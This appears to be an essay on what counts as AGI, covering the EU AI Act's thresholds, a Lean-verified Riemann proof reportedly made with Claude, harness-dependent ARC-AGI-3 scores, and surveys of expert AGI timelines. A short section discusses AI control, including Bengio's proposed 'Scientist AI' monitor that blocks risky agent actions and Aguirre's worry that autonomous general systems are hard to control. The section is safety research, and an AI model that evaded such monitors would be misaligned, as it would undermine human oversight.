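The EU's lawmakers needed a category they could enforce, and they avoided AGI. The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model", without comparing it to a human being, as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products.

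"Significant generality" is still vague, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough numerical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models that do only a narrow set of tasks are an exception, so a model that only transcribes speech does not count even if training it took $10^{24}$ calculations.

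The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever product the model ends up in, which avoids the main weakness of the product-by-product approach in the 2016 White House report.

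Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and a fixed threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then in a little over two years a developer could match a model at the $10^{25}$ threshold with a tenth of the compute. The Commission can change the threshold, however, and the law shows that people can draw a workable line between narrow and general models without agreeing on what AGI is. Today's leading chatbots are on the general side of that line.

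### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

General systems can be far better at some tasks than at others, which people often call "jagged" capability. A recent example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This was the announcement Alexandr Wang was reacting to. Instead of a paper, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

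A check of this kind can mislead people mainly if the code proves a different, easier statement or if the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed both possibilities the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Using two independent tools, they found that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean. Experts had already examined the wording of Mathlib's statement carefully. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the proof.

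In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran his own checks at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

Bugs in Lean's checkers were a worry because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that several were discovered in a short burst earlier in the year. He responded by writing a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

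The proof is therefore almost certainly correct. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The prize therefore can't be awarded before about the end of 2028.

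The proof is hard to understand. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke. On 25 November, Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic published a shorter version, which they had used Claude to cut to about 76,000 lines of code. According to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, nobody had yet read this version in full. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account of the ideas with help from three AI systems, but that some steps are still missing.

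It is also hard to say how much credit Claude deserves, because outsiders can check the proof but have to rely on Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach. In *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Eisenstadt and Metz quote him saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that sells Claude, and he published a day after its shares began trading.

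ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. The company had better information than any outside forecaster, yet its expectation turned out to be wrong within about three months.

The same generation of models has equally surprising weaknesses. In the week of the shortened proof, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who keeps trying to get good prose out of them and finds it very hard. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions and repeated steps in loops, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

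People who are exceptional at one hard task can usually do easier ones too. Anyone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also finish a long spreadsheet without repeating the same steps. This inference fails for AI, perhaps partly because a model can practise proofs with a computer marking every attempt, while no program can reliably mark an essay. It is therefore a mistake to infer from a model's proofs that AI will soon be superhuman at everything, or from its bad prose that it can't really do mathematics.

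### Two scores for one model

Even on a single test, it can be hard to say what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few moves as possible. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for the model.

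The difference came from the "harness", the software that passes the game to the model and stores information for later moves. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra. It preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

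| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories, so a fair comparison would show a smaller jump.

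Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The standard one is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is closer to the performance a customer would get. Both scores measure the model and its software together, so a programmer can make a system more general without changing the model.

In a third setup, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze-like game it had never seen, the general model built a set of narrow tools, starting with a program to find paths and then adding others to handle combat and predict where the guards would patrol.

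### Whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports Brockman's admission that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. The term no longer affects OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so Brockman could use it without legal consequences. Days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said, "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

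Their side can argue that if people raise the standard for AI whenever a machine meets it, no machine will ever qualify. For decades people treated the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, as that standard. In TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen says that ChatGPT "blew right through" the test and hardly anyone stopped to appreciate it. Brockman also said earlier in 2026 that AGI would be "jagged", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Human experts are uneven too, and on that view a model can fail strangely at some tasks and still be AGI if it can do almost any intellectual task on a computer.

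ARC Prize, whose test gave Astra its most impressive result, declined to call it AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, needing fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels in the harness with OpenAI's features. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life lack.

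OpenAI's own definition is also a problem for Brockman, because it requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the earlier Astra by 6.2 points on an internal successor to that test. The gain shows that the newer model improved on the earlier one, but not that either outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

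Some of the other objections now look weaker. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 lecture, but a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years is hard to describe as imitation. He may still be right that people see more humanity in these systems than is there.

Mondaq's *Special Edition* distinguishes the ability to reason from the ability to act in the world and get results. It concludes that AI can now reason, though unevenly, but has a long way to go in acting effectively. That seems roughly right, and it explains how informed people can disagree about the same model. Huang once claimed that AGI had been achieved because an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars, but he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia.

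Nobody has yet shown that AGI exists under the demanding definitions. A forecaster who predicted AGI by 2026 would be right by Andreessen's standard but could not yet prove it by OpenAI's. But nobody in the dispute thinks that Astra is narrow. An author who avoids speculation by writing about "AI in use" will still have to discuss general-purpose models.

### Building narrow AI on purpose

Some researchers treat the distinction between narrow and general AI as a choice about what to build, and think people should keep to narrow or tool-like AI because it is safer.

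In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One service could design others. Together they might do everything people want from a superintelligence, without any single system with its own long-term goals. This was partly a forecast, and the rise of general-purpose models has counted against it, though companies often divide work among many copies of a model.

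In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, worries about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He thinks these are much harder to control than systems with only one or two of those properties, such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. He wants governments to cap the compute that developers use to train and run models. He proposes a training limit of $10^{27}$ calculations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

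In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be general but not autonomous. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions. It could also guard other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Because the Scientist AI would be general, a policy of allowing only narrow AI would rule out one of the main proposals for making AI safe.

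The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do so safely. Bengio signed it. The ban would not cover the general-purpose models of the time or narrow systems such as AlphaFold, so people can support it without wanting all AI to be narrow.

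### Why narrow AI may not stay narrow

One reply to these proposals is that general models often do a specialist's job better than a specialised model. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. With carefully designed prompts and no extra medical training, it scored 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained specially for medicine. Microsoft had an interest in the result as OpenAI's partner, and exam scores don't measure how well a model performs with real patients. But a hospital choosing between two models will usually want the more accurate one.

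Specialisation still helps. OpenAI says Astra for Law scored higher on legal work than the general model. But it started from the general model, so the buyer gets better legal work without the safety that Aguirre hopes to gain from narrowness. Programs like Stockfish are different because their designers built them for one problem from the start. A general model can run them as tools, so it doesn't need to replace them.

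A programmer can also turn a model that only answers questions into an agent quite easily, by writing a program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. A programmer published Auto-GPT, which did roughly this, within about two weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. It worked badly, but later agents work much better. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that customers would push developers to build agents, because a system that acts is more useful than one that waits for a person to act on its advice.

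These replies show that narrow AI is unlikely to win by market forces alone, but not that it would be unsafe or useless if governments required it. Aguirre and Bengio know about the commercial pressure, which is why Aguirre wants legal limits. Those limits would have to cover the software around a model as well as the model, since Astra's two scores show how much that software can add.

The checking of Alpöge's proof suggests a more modest use for narrow systems, which is to check the work of general ones. Lean's checker, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls "hyper-literal and remorseless", is about as narrow as software gets. It gave mathematicians good reason to trust a general model's work that none of them could follow. This was possible because the Riemann hypothesis can be stated exactly in code, whereas nobody can write a comparable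 statement of what makes a medical treatment wise or a law fair.

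## What expert surveys say about dates, and how the wording changes the answer

There is no agreed test for AGI, so researchers who ask experts when it will arrive have to write their own definitions. Groups of AI researchers surveyed between 2012 and 2024 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from about 2040 to 2061. But a small change to the question has moved the date by as much as a century.

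### Surveys of AI researchers from 2012 to 2024

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance of such a machine by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

In four later surveys, Katja Grace and various colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is harder to reach because machines must do every task. They told participants to assume that no major disaster interrupts science. In the later questionnaires, they also told participants to consider when such machines will be feasible, not when firms will adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, could therefore accept an early date for HLMI without giving up their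 main argument.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a similar group in 2019 but used a lower standard, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) went back to the 2017 paper's definition for surveys in 2022 and 2023.

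The latest survey in the series took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from Grace's research project AI Impacts, describes the sample, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the dates.

| Survey | People in the analysis | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
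|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | As in 2016 | 2042 |

(The dates also depend slightly on how researchers combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues' method changes the 2016 result to 2058, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave that year's result as 2059.)

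Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave almost the same date as those surveyed in 2016, which is odd because the 2019 standard was easier to meet. Either researchers had become more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition. Zhang and colleagues also put the original question to 49 people who had answered it in 2016, and the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. That suggests growing pessimism, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

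Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast date moved 18 years earlier. Many researchers probably changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording can't explain the change, because Grace's team kept the same definition. The larger 2023 sample doesn't explain it either, because researchers from the four publication venues the team added held similar opinions to the rest.

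Other answers make the shift harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. A smaller shift is natural for tasks that people already expected within a decade. But 18 of the tasks were also in the 2016 survey, and the 2023 participants expected 15 of those later than the 2016 participants had, even though they expected HLMI much sooner. Participants don't seem to have based their HLMI dates on their views about particular tasks.

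### All tasks or all occupations

Grace's team asks other participants about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In every survey, researchers put full automation decades later than HLMI. It should be possible no later than HLMI, because a machine that can do every task can do all the tasks that make up a job.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
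|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2016, forecasts for AI research conflicted with forecasts for all tasks. The sample as a whole gave even odds that machines could do every task, which includes AI research, within 45 years. But participants who had gone to university in Europe gave even odds that machines could replace AI researchers within 80 years. Those who had studied in Asia said 109 years, and those who had studied in North America said 124.

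Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before forecasting the automation of all occupations, participants had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date. The word "occupation" may also make people think of unions and nervous employers, although participants were told to consider only what is feasible.

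*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect but wrongly attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the question about tasks. This can make the gap look less puzzling than it is. A later date for all occupations would be no surprise if Grace's team had asked about most professions and a typical person, but they asked about every task.

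### Naming a year or naming a probability

Each question also comes in two forms. Half the participants name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both forms.

In 2023, survey participants who named years gave even odds of HLMI within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same inconsistency in the original answers. The median person asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20 years, but the median person asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that asking people to name years shortened their timelines by 57%.

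Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two, and later surveys do the same. The well-known 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups who gave quite different answers. Someone could take any of these dates from the 2023 survey:

| Answers used | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| All tasks, from people who named years | 2040 |
| All tasks, both forms | 2047 |
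| All tasks, from people who gave probabilities | 2057 |
| Tasks and occupations combined by Adamczewski | 2073 |
| All occupations, both forms | 2116 |

Adamczewski found that people had reported the 2047 result far more widely than the 2116 result, although the original paper gives both equal prominence. A reader who sees only one could easily think that researchers broadly agree on it.

### Disagreement behind a single date

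To get a group date, Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The average can represent an opinion that nobody holds. If half of a group is certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2080, and the other half is certain that they won't, the average is 50%. Adamczewski found a somewhat similar split in the real answers about occupations, with one large cluster of people who put the chance by 2080 near zero and another who put it near 100%.

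As Zhang and colleagues point out, the curves also assume that the event will eventually happen, so they misrepresent anyone who thinks it may never happen.

Adamczewski recommends giving a range instead of one date. By his calculation, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%, so the same plan probably wouldn't suit both groups.

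The participants were also unsure how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. In 2023 the median answer was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Most researchers didn't share I. J. Good's expectation of a short wait, but at least half thought superintelligence more likely than not within those thirty years.

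### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers don't reply to these surveys. Portfolio reports that Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses for the December 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses. The review of forecasting methods warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the predicted dates too early.

The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Grace's team thinks it probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team takes its names from. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. The staff have seen unreleased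 models, but they also have a financial interest in excitement about AI, so it isn't obvious whose judgement is better.

In the 2016 survey, forecasts varied with where participants had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave even odds of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. Seniority and number of citations did not predict the dates, so it is hard to attribute the 44-year gap to technical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found a similar regional divide in 2019.

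### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts from several fields, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

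These are conditional forecasts, so experts did not give even odds of AGI by 2050. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it happens, gives a probability by 2050 of

$$0.8\times 0.5=0.4$$

or 40%. Her unconditional median is later than 2050.

The panel's date is later than the 2042 from Grace's latest survey, even though the panel answered sixteen months after that survey and its definition leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing. This may be because the panel includes many people who don't do AI research. It may also be because the date is for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Judging by the current dispute about GPT-6 Astra, that could be years after AGI is built.

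Forecasts of how a panel will answer are easy to misreport as forecasts of AI progress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* raised this problem with an earlier question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a fifth of her colleagues to choose "rapid", should have answered 20% for "rapid" even though she thought it impossible.

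The Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, although in the 2022 tournament they were much less worried than AI experts about extinction. The Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

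### Metaculus and easier definitions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its users expect AGI much sooner than the experts in these surveys. In late July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". For each question, a single system has to pass four tests, which are roughly these:

| Weakly general AI | General AI system |
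|---|---|
| Pass for human in conversation, at the standard of a former chatbot contest | Pass for human over two hours with expert judges, using text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Average 90% on questions from many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Beat 75% of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt |
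| Explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to nurse a patient or run a restaurant kitchen, so it makes sense to expect such a system before HLMI. The four years between the two Metaculus dates give some idea of how much the definition matters when the website and method stay the same. But the gap between Metaculus and the surveys isn't only due to definitions, because the researchers in Grace's latest survey answered before OpenAI released GPT-5, and Metaculus users had seen another year and a half of progress.

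With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22% said that such a system existed, and about 4% said that nobody could build one. The poll is too small and informal for the exact percentages to mean much, but it shows that some researchers think AGI has already arrived while others expect it in the next century.

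### Armstrong and Sotala on old predictions

People were predicting dates for human-level AI long before there were systematic surveys of researchers. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 of these predictions, going back to 1950. More than a third said AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed. Sceptics have often cited the paper to argue that AI experts have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive.

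In 2016, Grace showed in a post for AI Impacts that the comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken, because the data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, for example by an appeal to expert authority, and they agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations, people working on AGI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that those working on AGI were better informed.

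The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that mistake. That distance is suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to make a prediction exciting and far enough off that few people will remember it. But the surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave 45, 41 and 38 years, which suggests that researchers don't always say "about twenty years" out of habit. The 2023 and 2024 surveys do fall in the range, at 24 and 18 years, so a sceptic looking only at those could say that nothing has changed since 1950.

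### Which dates matter for planning

The effects of wording suggest that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. They might still know a good deal about the next few years of their own field. Their lack of a settled date also doesn't make AGI more likely to be far off.

Wording also makes less difference to the early dates, which matter most for deciding when to start preparing. In 2023, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the 50% date by 69 years, from 2047 to 2116, but the 10% date by only ten, from 2027 to 2037. Anyone who cites 2116 to show that AGI is remote should therefore mention that the same participants gave full automation a 10% chance of becoming feasible within 14 years.

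## How past AI forecasts turned out

Most of the dates in these surveys are still years away, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. But forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about AI, and enough of these have come due to show which way the forecasters tended to err.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is best known for its estimates of the chance of human extinction. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, also made short-term forecasts about AI, climate technology and weapons.

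*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts on their own, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions before forecasting again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

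By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
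| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four results in the table were not independent, because a better language model can score higher on all four tests at once. They are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four results would happen only if the results were independent.

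The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but perhaps only because they were more optimistic about technology. On climate questions, that optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 320,000, and the machines removed about 10,000. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

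Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants could not beat two simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This supports extrapolating AI trends less than it may seem to, because the rules did well partly on unlikely events that never happened and on quantities that change slowly.

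Participants' short-range accuracy did not indicate whose estimates of long-range risk to trust, since its correlations with their views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. One likely reason is that the participants most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage of the full report quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If two people make the same forecasts for the next three years, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about the rest of the century.

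### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the outcome counts as 1 and the Brier scores are:

$$\text{Superforecasters: }(0.023-1)^2\approx 0.955$$

$$\text{Experts: }(0.086-1)^2\approx 0.835$$

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. If 2.3% had been the true probability, the superforecasters' expected score would have been only 0.022, though a single bad score doesn't prove that 2.3% was unreasonable in 2022.

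The two scores are fairly close, even though the experts gave gold nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could check estimates of extinction risk. A logarithmic score, here minus the natural logarithm of the stated probability, separates the groups more clearly, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

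### Other forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. The best score on MATH, one of the benchmarks, was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

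Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had published a day later, the best score on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the timing can't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the score in 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3%.

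In the contest, AI improved much faster than expected on MMLU and somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in video. It improved more slowly than expected at classifying images altered to fool it.

Forecasters who took the surprise seriously did much better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered predictions for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did, but the Hypermind forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

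Ajeya Cotra's January forecast is a less certain case. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and on her blog Planned Obsolescence she also gave a 20% chance that METR's longest reported horizon would be below about 15 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, she guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December.

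METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, which rules out Cotra's lower figure, but it may never be able to determine with its current tasks whether AI's horizon passed 24 hours in 2026. Cotra may be right that her forecast was too low, but so far that is only her opinion.

The 2026 expert panel's forecast for software tasks won't fall due for years, but it already looks slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert said that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes in February 2026, which leaves

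$$\log_2\frac{480}{63}\approx 2.9\text{ doublings}$$

Even if the experts meant the first day of 2030, their forecast would require each doubling to take about 16 months. METR's long-run doubling time is seven months, which puts the date in late 2027. The experts could still be right if progress slows sharply, but they would need a reason to expect that.

### Forecasts of machines that didn't arrive

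The most famous failures are much older. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's passed before 2000, even on a generous reading of "generation".

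These forecasters had no benchmark scores to extrapolate, and they were predicting general ability rather than results on a particular test. Their failure is good evidence that brilliant researchers can misjudge how much remains to be done, but weaker evidence about whether Cotra can extend a measured trend by twelve months.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, an increase of about 5% a year. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. One hospital can't represent the whole profession, but this example shows that an employer can adopt AI widely and still hire more of the people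 it was expected to replace.
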